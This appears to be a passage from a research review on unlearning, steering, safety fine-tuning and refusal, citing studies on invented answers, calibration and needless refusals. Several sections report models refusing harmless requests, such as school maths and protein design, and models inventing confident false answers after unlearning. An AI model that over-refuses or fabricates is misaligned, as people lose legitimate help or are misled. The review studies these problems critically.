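| Has he written other books? | Wrongly says no | Invents the title "Le Jour de Rêve" | Mentions the "Paganism genre" |
| How did his parents' jobs influence him? | Names no jobs | Gives the wrong jobs | Gives the right jobs |

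Six of the nine replies contain false or made-up content, two are evasive and one is correct. None is an admission of ignorance. The paper uses these replies as illustrations, so these counts do not measure how often each kind of reply occurs.

Turani and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model away from the stored object of a fact and leaves the subject and relation intact. Their explanation resembles the earlier hypothesis that a model invents answers when it still recognises a name, but they did not test whether the steered models recognised Al-Kuwaiti. The model may also have borrowed details from similar biographies, such as that of Jaime Vasquez, an author it was supposed to remember, whose father is a chef.

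Steering also seems to push models away from the right answers, rather than just remove their knowledge of them. Turani and colleagues tested whether the probability a model gave to the right answers could separate forgotten questions from ones the model had never seen. The test scored 1.00 before steering and about 0.25 after it, where 0.5 is chance. The score after steering means that the model tended to give the forgotten answers a lower probability than answers it had never learned. If steering had only removed the knowledge, the score should have been about 0.5.

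This avoidance raises the score on their main measure of forgetting, which tracks how unlikely the true answer has become. They compared steering with an instruction to refuse, both triggered by the same gate. For the 1-billion-parameter model and two forgotten authors, steering scored 0.68 and the instruction 0.13. However, the replies under the instruction still overlapped heavily with the true answers (0.80, against 0.50 under steering). A real refusal would share few words with the answer, so the small model may often have ignored the instruction. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well refusal works when the model complies.

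### When the gate makes a mistake

If a question matches no cluster, the model runs unchanged, so its answer and confidence are the same as without steering. The paper's examples show how this can help with neighbouring authors, whom the model was meant to remember. The gated model answered correctly that Luis Marcelo Garcia's father is a podiatrist and his mother a tailor. Two models unlearned by other methods gave fluent but false answers about such authors. One, unlearned with SatImp, which changes the weights, gave the jobs of Garcia's parents as electrician and surgeon. The other, unlearned with NPO, gave "The Last Warlock" as another book by Evelyn Desmet, when the expected answer was "Echoes of Nowhere".

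The gate opened for 86% of the questions about forgotten authors. The other 14% reached the unchanged model, which could still reveal the facts. The gate also wrongly opened for 1% of held-out questions that Turani and colleagues describe as unrelated.

Questions about similar authors are the harder case. Most retained questions had a similarity of around 0.42 to the nearest cluster, but some exceeded the threshold of 0.55 because all the authors come from the same fictional world. For those questions, the gate steers the model away from one author's facts while the model answers about another. The paper does not include these answers, but given the replies about Al-Kuwaiti, they seem likely to contain plausible but wrong details.

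A gate that only matched words worked about as well as one that used the text encoder, which suggests that the gate responds to broad topics rather than exact meaning. It might then open for a harmless question that mentions the target, much as Dang and colleagues found that certain words acted as triggers after unlearning.

Steering without a gate can severely damage knowledge the model should keep. When Turani and colleagues combined all the clusters into one vector and steered every input, the 1-billion-parameter model's score on this knowledge fell from 0.60 to zero, and the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell by about a fifth. Some of the loss may come from merging the clusters, since they did this and removed the gate in the same test. They measured fluency only on questions about forgotten authors, so the results don't show whether the lost answers became inventions or gibberish.

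### Clamping some inputs and not others

Clamping can also depend on the input. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, selected features of Gemma-2-2B that were much more active on hazardous biology than on ordinary Wikipedia text. For an input of *T* tokens, they computed the share on which at least one selected feature was active:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens with an active selected feature}}{T}$$

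They clamped the features only if this share exceeded a threshold *τ*. An earlier, unconditional method clamps a feature wherever it is active, even if only one word in a harmless question activates it.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, apply the condition to each token instead. Their Clamp Prime method clamps a feature only when its strength exceeds a threshold slightly above zero. Refusal Clamp checks ten features and, when one exceeds a threshold, clamps a different feature that an automatic labelling tool associated with refusal.

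| Study and method | WMDP biology, before → after | MMLU subjects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Muhamed: unconditional clamping | 100% → 59.22% | 100% → 99.03% |
| Muhamed: RMU | 100% → 50.00% | 100% → 99.47% |
| Muhamed: conditional clamping | 100% → 29.64% | 100% → 99.34% |
| Khoriaty: RMU | 58.60% → 31.50% | 57.10% → 58.34% |
| Khoriaty: Clamp Prime | 58.60% → 29.85% | 57.10% → 55.17% |
| Khoriaty: Refusal Clamp | 58.60% → 27.18% | 57.10% → 53.52% |

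Muhamed and colleagues kept only questions that the original model answered correctly with the options in every possible order, so its starting accuracy is 100%. Their conditional method brought accuracy on hazardous biology close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model lost only two of 305 MMLU questions. This method also selected its features differently from the unconditional one, so the condition does not account for the whole difference between their results. In a separate test that clamped the same features with and without the condition, strong unconditional clamping also removed the target knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy, while conditional clamping kept MMLU accuracy above 99%.

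These MMLU scores are weak evidence about neighbouring knowledge, because both studies tested mainly history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and neither reports a score for ordinary virology. Muhamed and colleagues set their threshold so that about 5% of ordinary Wikipedia passages would exceed it, but passages about viruses probably exceed it much more often. Some of the features that Khoriaty and colleagues clamped are labelled as mentions of the coronavirus pandemic or as terms for respiratory conditions and treatments. If those labels are accurate, a question about treating a cough could trigger the clamp.

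In a second experiment, Muhamed and colleagues tested more closely related topics by making a model forget the Harry Potter books but keep a fan encyclopedia about them. The model's score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.90 to 1.79, while its score on the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.28 to 37.10. With news articles, the score fell from 29.51 to 0.44 on the forgotten set and from 26.78 to 25.65 on the retained set. Conditional clamping can apparently remove knowledge of one text and keep knowledge of a closely related one, at least in a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on both.

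Neither study counted invented answers. Refusal Clamp might encourage them, despite its name, because it sets the refusal feature to −500. If the feature is labeled correctly, that should push the model away from refusing. On multiple-choice questions, invented answers would look like successful forgetting.

### Detecting a false answer without correcting it

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering a model along a direction that reveals hallucinations can also correct them. They used 500 trivia questions and seven ordinary models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a probe to tell activations that preceded right answers from those that preceded wrong ones, and computed the average difference between the two groups.

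They then added or subtracted that difference at one layer, just before the model generated its first word. They tried three strengths in each direction, and none corrected a wrong answer in any model.

Such a complete failure is surprising because the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, got more than 150 questions wrong, and even a random disturbance might have corrected one or two. The steering may have barely changed the replies or may have broken them, and Roy and colleagues do not report which. They also did not steer several layers or positions at once, so a broader intervention might work better.

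The test also counted only correct answers as successes. Steering along one direction can't be expected to supply a fact the model lacks, but it might turn a false answer into an admission of ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues did this by strengthening unknown-entity features, so their result is compatible with this one.

The probes were weak detectors, with best scores from 0.58 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer scored 0.02 to 0.10 higher in the paper's detailed results, though the abstract gives a maximum of 0.157. But probes can give a warning before the model writes anything, so a system could pass a doubtful question to a person. All seven models were unaltered, so the experiment does not show whether the probes or the answer probabilities still work after steering has removed a capability.

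### Confidence on neighbouring facts

No result in these five papers shows how well a steered model's confidence matches its accuracy on neighbouring facts. This would be fairly easy to test, because a tester can ask the same model the same question with steering on and off. Any difference beyond the normal variation between runs would come from the steering.

For a gated method, an average over all neighbouring questions could be misleading. Suppose the gate wrongly opens for 10 of 1,000 such questions, and all 10 answers change from right to wrong while the model stays equally confident. The expected calibration error over the whole set would rise by at most 0.01. The tester would need to score separately the questions that open the gate.

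## Does safety fine-tuning produce invention, refusal or lost calibration?

Safety fine-tuning, like steering, changes how a model responds without removing the facts it has learned. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, and looks for the components that turn recognition of harm into refusal. A model can therefore recognise that a question about making a nerve agent is harmful and decline to answer, while still knowing the chemistry.

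Suppose a medical student asks the same model how nerve agents affect the body. The model might refuse, give an answer with misplaced confidence, or invent an answer. There is strong evidence that safety fine-tuning causes needless refusals. Chat models also lose calibration during training, but the safety examples may not be the cause. The evidence on invention is weak and mostly indirect.

### How harmless words become refusal triggers

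Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual training objective as a weighted sum. With *H* for harmful requests paired with refusals *r*, *B* for harmless requests paired with helpful answers *y*, and *ℓ* for the ordinary training loss,

$$\mathcal L = \alpha\sum_{(x,r)\in H}\ell(r\mid x) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell(y\mid x)$$

The first sum doesn't specify which part of a request justifies the refusal. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" as well as the fraud. All of these predict a refusal in the training data, so the model may learn to refuse harmless requests that contain the same phrases. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

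To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmless versions to resemble the originals less and less. The researchers fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which had refused almost nothing before, and counted its refusals.

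| Harmless requests | Before | Refusals only (*α* = 1) | Mixed with ordinary examples (*α* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Also reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With mixed training, refusals became less common as requests became less similar to the training data, much as unlearning does less damage to topics further from its target. This is consistent with measurements inside a Llama 2 model, where harmless requests that the model refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than requests that it answered.

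Adding general instructions did little to stop the model from refusing harmless requests. The researchers compared adding about 22,000 such instructions with adding 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the fine-tuned Llama refused.

| Test | Before | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 trigger-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
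| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard over-refusal prompts (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems has learned to refuse almost everything, not only questions near the target. The training method affects how far refusals spread. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the general examples instead, the same Llama refused none of the mathematics problems and 6.7% of the Koala requests, but still refused 98.5% of the OR-Bench prompts, which resemble harmful requests.

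Xue and colleagues write that their trigger-based examples bring refusals below the original level. None of the fine-tuning results above supports this, and refusals on OR-Bench were still three and a half times as common as before. The experiment does isolate the effect of refusal training unusually well, because the model started with almost no refusals. But it can't detect invention, because the researchers searched replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and a false answer therefore counted as a successful response.

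### Harmless questions about dangerous subjects

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model fine-tuned to give a fixed refusal declined 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models further safety training on multi-turn conversations. The models had already learned to refuse some requests, so the table shows the effect of additional training. PHTest is another set of harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal. Circuit breaking disrupts the activations behind harmful replies.

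| Further training | Llama 3 8B: XSTest | Llama 3 8B: PHTest | Qwen2.5 7B: XSTest | Qwen2.5 7B: PHTest | Mistral 7B: XSTest | Mistral 7B: PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 13.7% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 27.2% | 57.3% | 46.0% | 53.7% | 53.6% | 58.7% |
| DPO | 20.0% | 41.0% | 21.6% | 32.3% | 25.2% | 37.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.8% | 35.3% | 58.4% | 85.3% | 38.4% | 71.3% |
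| Circuit breaking | 23.6% | 52.0% | 20.6% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| X-Boundary | 8.4% | 28.7% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 26.3% |

Every method increased needless refusals on both tests in all three models. But as with unlearning, MMLU accuracy barely changed, falling by at most 1.2 points.

Lu and colleagues argue that models trained with the older methods never learn a precise boundary between harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subject, such as a question about what methamphetamine does to the body. Their method, X-Boundary, trains on such harmless questions and pushes their activations away from those of refusals. It caused fewer needless refusals than the other methods in every column of the table. Xue and colleagues got better results from a few harmless examples close to the target than from thousands of general ones, so the choice of retained examples seems to matter more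 than their number.

### What circuit breakers output

Circuit breaking does not teach the model a new reply. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced it in a form called representation rerouting. With *h* for an activation in the original model and *h*′ for the corresponding activation in the trained one, it minimises two losses, one on harmful text and one on text to keep:

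$$\mathcal L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h, h')\bigr), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h'\rVert$$

The rerouting loss reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. Unlike RMU's loss, it lets different activations stay different, so it does not force the collapse described earlier. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss for the same purpose. Training failed to converge on Llama 3, and Mistral's conversation score fell to 7.1, compared with 7.5 for rerouting.

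When a circuit breaker activates, the model may start a harmful reply and then switch to meaningless text, which is incoherence rather than confabulation. Zou and colleagues suggest that a monitor could detect the sudden change in activations, stop the output and tell the user why. A user with a harmless question would then at least know the system had blocked the answer.

Both models still refused few harmless requests in ordinary use. On 500 such requests from real conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral (7 more requests) and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 (20 more). The count used perplexity as well as refusal phrases, so it should have included gibberish too. But probably few of these requests were close to the harmful training data. XSTest would have been a harder test, but Zou and colleagues had included it in the retain set.

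Lu and colleagues trained circuit breakers that activated much more often near the target. Llama 3's refusals on OR-Bench rose from 8% to 36%. This increase may overstate the problem with the original circuit breakers, because Lu and colleagues added multi-turn attacks to the training data.

Models may lose less of their knowledge near the target than of their willingness to answer. In RippleBench, rerouting (listed there as RR) reduced accuracy relatively little on topics close to hazardous biology. Zou and colleagues also found almost no change on TruthfulQA, where Llama 3 stayed at 51.7% and Mistral went from 66.8% to 67.0%. Neither test shows what a model writes when a harmless question only partly activates the circuit breaker. It might write a fluent false answer, but that is conjecture.

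### Refusals that come from a filter

High refusal rates in commercial systems do not necessarily come from fine-tuning, because a provider can also block requests with a separate filter. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. Each task appeared in three versions that differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

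Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones. The researchers measured this ability with Youden's *J*, the share of dangerous prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

Anthropic's models refused far more than most, but 99.8% of their strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute these refusals to the way users access the models rather than to the weights. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found a similar pattern on RareBench, a medical benchmark. Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 questions. Every refusal was an empty reply, which indicated that the question was blocked before the model wrote anything.

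A provider's own tests can give a very different impression from a user's experience. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but it refused 64% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate environments in text. On the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 coding items but 11 of 334 items about games. A filter for computer-security requests might explain that difference, but the benchmark does not establish the cause.

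Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Sending the same questions to both models would show how many of Fable 5.1's refusals come from the added safeguards rather than the weights.

### Calibration before and after chat training

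The loss of calibration has been known since OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for the finding that chat training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern in six newer open models. They compared each base model, which had only been pretrained, with its chat version on MMLU.

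| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Chat: accuracy | Chat: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 69.1% | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 79.3% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 73.0% | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 83.2% | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 58.1% | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 74.5% | 0.245 |

The chat versions were more accurate but much worse calibrated. Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right, and its ECE of 0.42 is about what it would have scored if it had been certain of every answer. In all three families, calibration worsened less in the larger model than in the smaller one.

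Most of the loss of calibration came from the training rather than the chat format. Without the usual markers for the user's and assistant's turns, the chat models' average expected calibration error was still 0.131 higher than the base models'. Adding the markers raised the difference to 0.158, partly because chat models report more confidence in answers that appear to be their own. Their confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 points higher when it appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

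Chat training could make a model overconfident even without safety training, because it also teaches the model to follow instructions and to write replies that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work showing that reward models, which score replies during preference training, often give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are correct. Any resulting overconfidence could affect every subject, including those where the model never learned to refuse.

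A developer could isolate the effect of the safety objective by training two copies of a model identically, except for leaving the refusal examples out of one, and comparing their calibration. MMLU's sections on virology and computer security would give a rough measure of calibration in neighbouring domains. The comparison would also need open-ended questions, because Epifantsev and colleagues found that chat models rarely refuse multiple-choice ones.

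### Hallucination and refusal in the same attention heads

If the same parts of a model affect both refusal and factual accuracy, training one could disturb the other. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues tested this in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) by using two existing methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful. Both methods improved its TruthfulQA score but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

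The researchers then trained a small set of added weights on false answers to find a single direction for hallucination, and steered the model away from it. Strong steering raised the TruthfulQA score from 14.4% to 26.1%, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 74.8%. Milder steering raised the TruthfulQA score only to 15.6% and compliance to 2.2%. Strong steering can damage many behaviours at once, so a comparison with random directions of the same strength would help show whether the link is specific to truthfulness.

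To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time. With *P* for an answer's probability in the full model and *P*₋ₐ for its probability without head *a*, they scored each head by

$$C_a = \log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P_{-a}(\text{wrong})} - \log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P_{-a}(\text{right})}$$

If disabling a head halves the probability of the wrong answer and leaves the probability of the right answer unchanged, the score is about 0.69, so the head supports the wrong answer. The researchers used the same method to find the heads that support refusal, with refusals and harmful replies as the two answers. The two groups overlapped, and steering toward truthfulness weakened heads in both, which would explain why refusals declined.

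Disabling the 20 heads with the greatest overlap weakened refusal. This is a limited test of the explanation, because the researchers chose those heads partly for their role in refusal. Disabling them would probably have weakened refusal even if they played no part in hallucination.

The trade-off may also be avoidable. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate the refusal features in the shared heads, then blocked any part of a training update that would change them. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, the model complied with 0.6% of harmful requests, compared with 2.9% after ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA. The original model scored 34.8% on TruthfulQA, which rose to 36.5% with their method and fell to 33.2% with ordinary LoRA.

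### Does refusal training cause invention?

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that overly aggressive safety training can suppress knowledge and increase hallucination. But their experiments mainly tested the reverse, by improving truthfulness and measuring refusal. Overlapping heads make it possible that safety training increases hallucination, but they do not show that it does. TruthfulQA is also a poor test of this, because its questions target common misconceptions rather than facts close to a dangerous subject.

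The limited evidence gives little support to the idea that safety fine-tuning makes models invent more. Circuit breakers greatly reduced harmful replies without lowering TruthfulQA scores. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in some coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. It also reported that Sonnet 5 hallucinated much less overall. Too much else changed between the two models to attribute that improvement to safety training, but a model can clearly refuse more without inventing more.

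Safety fine-tuning may also have little effect either way, because refusal examples mostly concern questions that the model could answer. They teach it to decline because of the subject rather than because it lacks the facts. A model could learn to refuse dangerous requests reliably and still make up a date when answering an ordinary virology question. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show that refusing requests and abstaining when unsure can be separate behaviours. The model rarely refused harmless requests, but on factual questions it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

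A model could still invent details when it neither fully refuses nor fully answers. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 leading models often hedged but partly helped with the most dangerous category of protein-design prompts. Such a reply might leave out the sensitive details or replace them with plausible false ones. Counting refusals can't show which happened, so an expert would have to check the content, ideally on harmless questions that prompt the same kind of partial answer.

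## Can a model be trained to say that it no longer knows?

After a removal, a model should decline a question because it no longer knows the answer, whereas safety fine-tuning trains it to decline because of the question's subject. Fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" may only stop it from stating knowledge it still has. Even if the developer removes the knowledge before this tuning, the model often takes back its "I don't know" as soon as someone asks whether it is sure.

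### Knowledge behind the refusal

The loss for refusal tuning doesn't act directly on the information the model would otherwise have used. Gu and colleagues saw the effect of this in the second model they tested. After refusal tuning, it declined 15.0% of open-ended questions about hazardous biology, up from 5.9%, but its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%. When asked a follow-up question, it maintained only 35% of its refusals. On Zephyr-7B, refusal tuning also reduced the share of test instructions the model followed, from 99.0% to 26.6%.

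A model can refuse every question on a topic and still retain information about it. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, after fine-tuning it on profiles of fictitious people. Instructed to answer only "I don't know", the model did so for all 120 questions about the people it was meant to forget. But when it had to choose one of four options, it was right 43.3% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Steering the model toward refusal gave a similar result, with a 92.5% refusal rate and 45.8% multiple-choice accuracy.

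Gu and colleagues also applied refusal tuning to Zephyr after RMU had removed most of the knowledge. The model then admitted ignorance on 63.4% of the questions, compared with 1.4% after RMU alone, but only 26.2% still counted as admissions after the follow-up. The training data may explain part of this drop. The prewritten refusals used for tuning included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which is a refusal on safety grounds, not an admission of ignorance. A model trained on safety refusals could reasonably answer "no" when asked whether it was really sure it didn't know.

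### A refusal direction in place of a random one

Gu and colleagues propose ReVa, which acts on the model's activations instead of its words. It uses RMU's loss but replaces the random direction *u* with a vector *r* that represents refusal. To find *r*, they asked the RMU model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, and averaged the activations from just before each reply. They then trained Zephyr for up to 150 steps to produce similar activations on the biology texts, with WikiText as the retain set. BLUR in the table is the extension of RMU from the same study.

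| Zephyr-7B | Admits ignorance | Still does after the follow-up | Share of admissions that survive | MMLU | Follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, then refusal tuning | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% | 56.8 | 86.8% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% | 57.6 | 94.6% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% | not given | not given |

ReVa made the admissions much more stable and reduced general ability less than refusal tuning did. The model answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, almost the same as after RMU alone (1,597). But it still didn't admit ignorance on many of the questions it couldn't answer. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 30.6%, so by the earlier correction for guessing it knew only about 7% of the answers. Even if it stated all of those correctly, it must have given an invented, evasive or incoherent reply to about 32% of the questions.

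A model could also pass the follow-up just by becoming more inclined to say "yes", because "yes" counts as standing by the admission. When asked to endorse their own answers to common-sense questions, the three models in the table said "yes" 83%, 91% and 95% of the time, and those that said it more often also stood by their admissions more often. Asking "Do you know the answer?" instead would show how much of the improvement comes from this tendency.

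In a longer test that used paraphrased questions over five rounds, the ReVa model's refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 41.2% in the third and 25.5% in the fifth. Since the model could answer few of the questions correctly, most of the replies that replaced those refusals were probably false or meaningless. A user who kept asking could therefore still get an invented answer. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose "I don't know" only 7.2% of the time, slightly less than after RMU alone, so the new behaviour did not carry over to that format.

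ReVa also depends on the earlier removal. When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU, the model kept its original accuracy of about 65% and declined fewer than 3% of the questions.

### The direction changes other behaviour too

RMU's random direction was a choice, and other directions can also suppress the target. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested directions that stand for recognisable concepts. To find each one, they trained a probe to tell two sets of prompts apart, such as true and untrue answers, and used the probe's weights as the direction *v*. They then trained the model to shift its original activation *h*₀ on forget-set text along *v*:

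$$h_\theta(t) \approx h_0(t) + c\,v$$

With a "truth" direction, Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, while its score on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. A random direction lowered WMDP accuracy slightly further, to 25.6%, but left the TruthfulQA score at 38.4%. MMLU fell from 58.4% to 54.9% with the truth direction and to 55.9% with the random one. The pattern was the same for Mistral-7B, which scored 34.1% on TruthfulQA with the truth direction and 28.6% with the random one.

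The researchers built the truth direction from half of TruthfulQA, so the gain may partly reflect the style of that test. Even so, training on biology texts had the side effect of changing how the model answered questions about unrelated subjects.

A refusal direction had a much larger unwanted effect. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 3.8% to 100%, and Zephyr's rose from 8.6% to 37.5%. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 62.5%. The direction came from contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so it represented refusal on safety grounds. ReVa's direction came from unanswerable questions, which may be why its model still followed most instructions.

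The two studies had different results on whether a refusal direction can suppress knowledge without RMU. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, it reduced Llama's WMDP accuracy from 58.7% to 31.8%, whereas ReVa alone had almost no effect on Zephyr. Dang and colleagues' method adds the direction to the original activation, while ReVa moves the activation to a fixed point. That difference, or a difference in strength, might explain the different results. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may only block access to the knowledge.

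### Separate training for forgetting and declining

Chen and colleagues argue that a model needs separate training to forget an answer and to admit that it no longer knows it. Their method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), uses one loss for each of these goals and a third for questions the model should still answer. The forgetting loss is the NPO loss, applied separately to each token that carries the fact instead of to the whole answer. For example, in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it lowers the probability of "Jasper Norwood" but not of the other words.

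The second loss teaches the model how to decline. The model writes replies to questions about the target, and a frozen copy of the original model gives a probability for each possible next word. The copy has instructions saying that it has no information about this person and must not guess. The model learns to match the copy's probabilities. Because it trains on its own replies, it also learns to recover after starting a wrong answer.

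The copy still knows the answer, however, and if a reply has already begun with "Jasper", it tends to continue with "Norwood". FASD therefore blocks the words of the answer, *B*, and rescales the copy's other probabilities:

$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\notin B}p(u)} \quad (v\notin B), \qquad \tilde p(v)=0 \quad (v\in B)$$

If the copy gave "Jasper" 40% and "I" 30%, the model would learn to give them 0% and 50%.

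For retained questions, the copy receives the right answer in its instructions, and the model again learns to match it. Training uses four retained questions for every question about the target.

The researchers gave the model fictitious profiles with photographs and made it forget 5% of them. A language model graded 50 replies from 0 to 5 for how well they admitted that the information was unavailable. A score of 0 means the reply gave the right answer, and 1 or 2 means it was an unsupported guess. The table shows the results when the researchers left out one part of the method. "Forced choice" means the model had to pick one of four options.

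| Qwen3-VL-8B | Forgotten people: forced choice | Grade for admitting ignorance | Retained people: accuracy | Retained people: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FASD | 15.8% | 4.42 | 62.3% | 1.2% |
| Without suppressing the fact | 50.0% | 4.10 | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| Without learning to decline | 58.3% | 1.09 | 60.2% | 0% |
| Without blocking answer words | 21.7% | 4.50 | 57.0% | 0.4% |
| Without the retained questions | 8.3% | 5.00 | 2.2% | 100% |

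The model that learned only to decline still picked the right answer half the time, which confirms that refusal tuning is weak. The model that learned only to suppress the fact almost never revealed the truth in its own words, scoring 4.88 out of 5 for avoiding this, but it scored only 1.09 for admitting ignorance because it usually guessed or broke down instead. More surprisingly, it still chose the right option 58.3% of the time, so a model can give a false answer in conversation while the fact is still accessible in another format.

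Full FASD scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which might mean that it had learned to avoid the right answer. If so, someone could look for the right answer in the option the model ranks last. Chen and colleagues found that the right answer ranked last for 24.2% of the questions, so this method would do no better than guessing. When they moved each answer through all four positions, accuracy averaged 27.7%.

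The method worked less well on a separate set of questions about the forgotten people, which were reworded and paired with altered photographs. Accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%, and the open-ended replies overlapped with the right answers almost as much as before (0.329, down from 0.354). Chen and colleagues did not grade these replies for admissions of ignorance, but a refusal shares few words with the right answer, so the model was probably still trying to answer many of the questions. The altered photographs are a likely cause, because accuracy was 3.9% when the researchers paraphrased the original questions without altering the photographs.

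### Less attention to the facts

Attention-Shifting, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, includes no training on refusals. It reduces the model's attention to words that carry facts, such as "father" and "hairdresser" in a sentence about an author's parents. To find these words, the researchers mask one word at a time and measure how much the uncertainty of the model's prediction changes. For an attention weight *a*ⱼ on word *j*, with *m*ⱼ equal to 1 for fact-bearing words and 0 for others, the new target is

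$$\hat a_j = \frac{a_j(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_k a_k(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

Suppose a model gives 50% of its attention to "hairdresser" and 50% to other words. With *λ* = 0.8, the share for "hairdresser" falls to about 17%. Small added modules learn to reproduce these adjusted attention weights on the forget set. A second loss slightly strengthens attention to important words in the retained texts.

On the TOFU benchmark, accuracy on neighbouring authors rose from 70% to 76%, while accuracy on general knowledge fell from 83% to 80%. Training on retained examples may explain some of the rise, because an older method that also trained on them gained 3 points. GPT-4 judged that none of the replies about forgotten authors were hallucinated. The hallucination rate was 7% when the researchers rephrased the questions and 5% to 7% when they changed the wording in other ways.

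A hallucination rate of zero does not mean the model admitted ignorance. When asked where Evelyn Desmet was born, it replied "Nobody knows." The original answer was Brussels, so this reply is a false statement about the world rather than an honest statement about the model's knowledge. Another reply began "Jaime was born on" before becoming garbled. Tan and colleagues counted a reply as hallucinated only if it was both coherent and false, and they do not report how many replies were abstentions. The method may therefore replace some invented answers with broken or empty replies.

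### Catching the fact as the model reasons

REDaCT, from Maccoby and Wang, leaves the model's weights unchanged and monitors its written reasoning. A small classifier checks each sentence for information about the target. At the first leak, the system deletes the rest of the reasoning, inserts a learned sequence of vectors and lets the model continue. It can repeat this up to three times, and it also checks the final answer.

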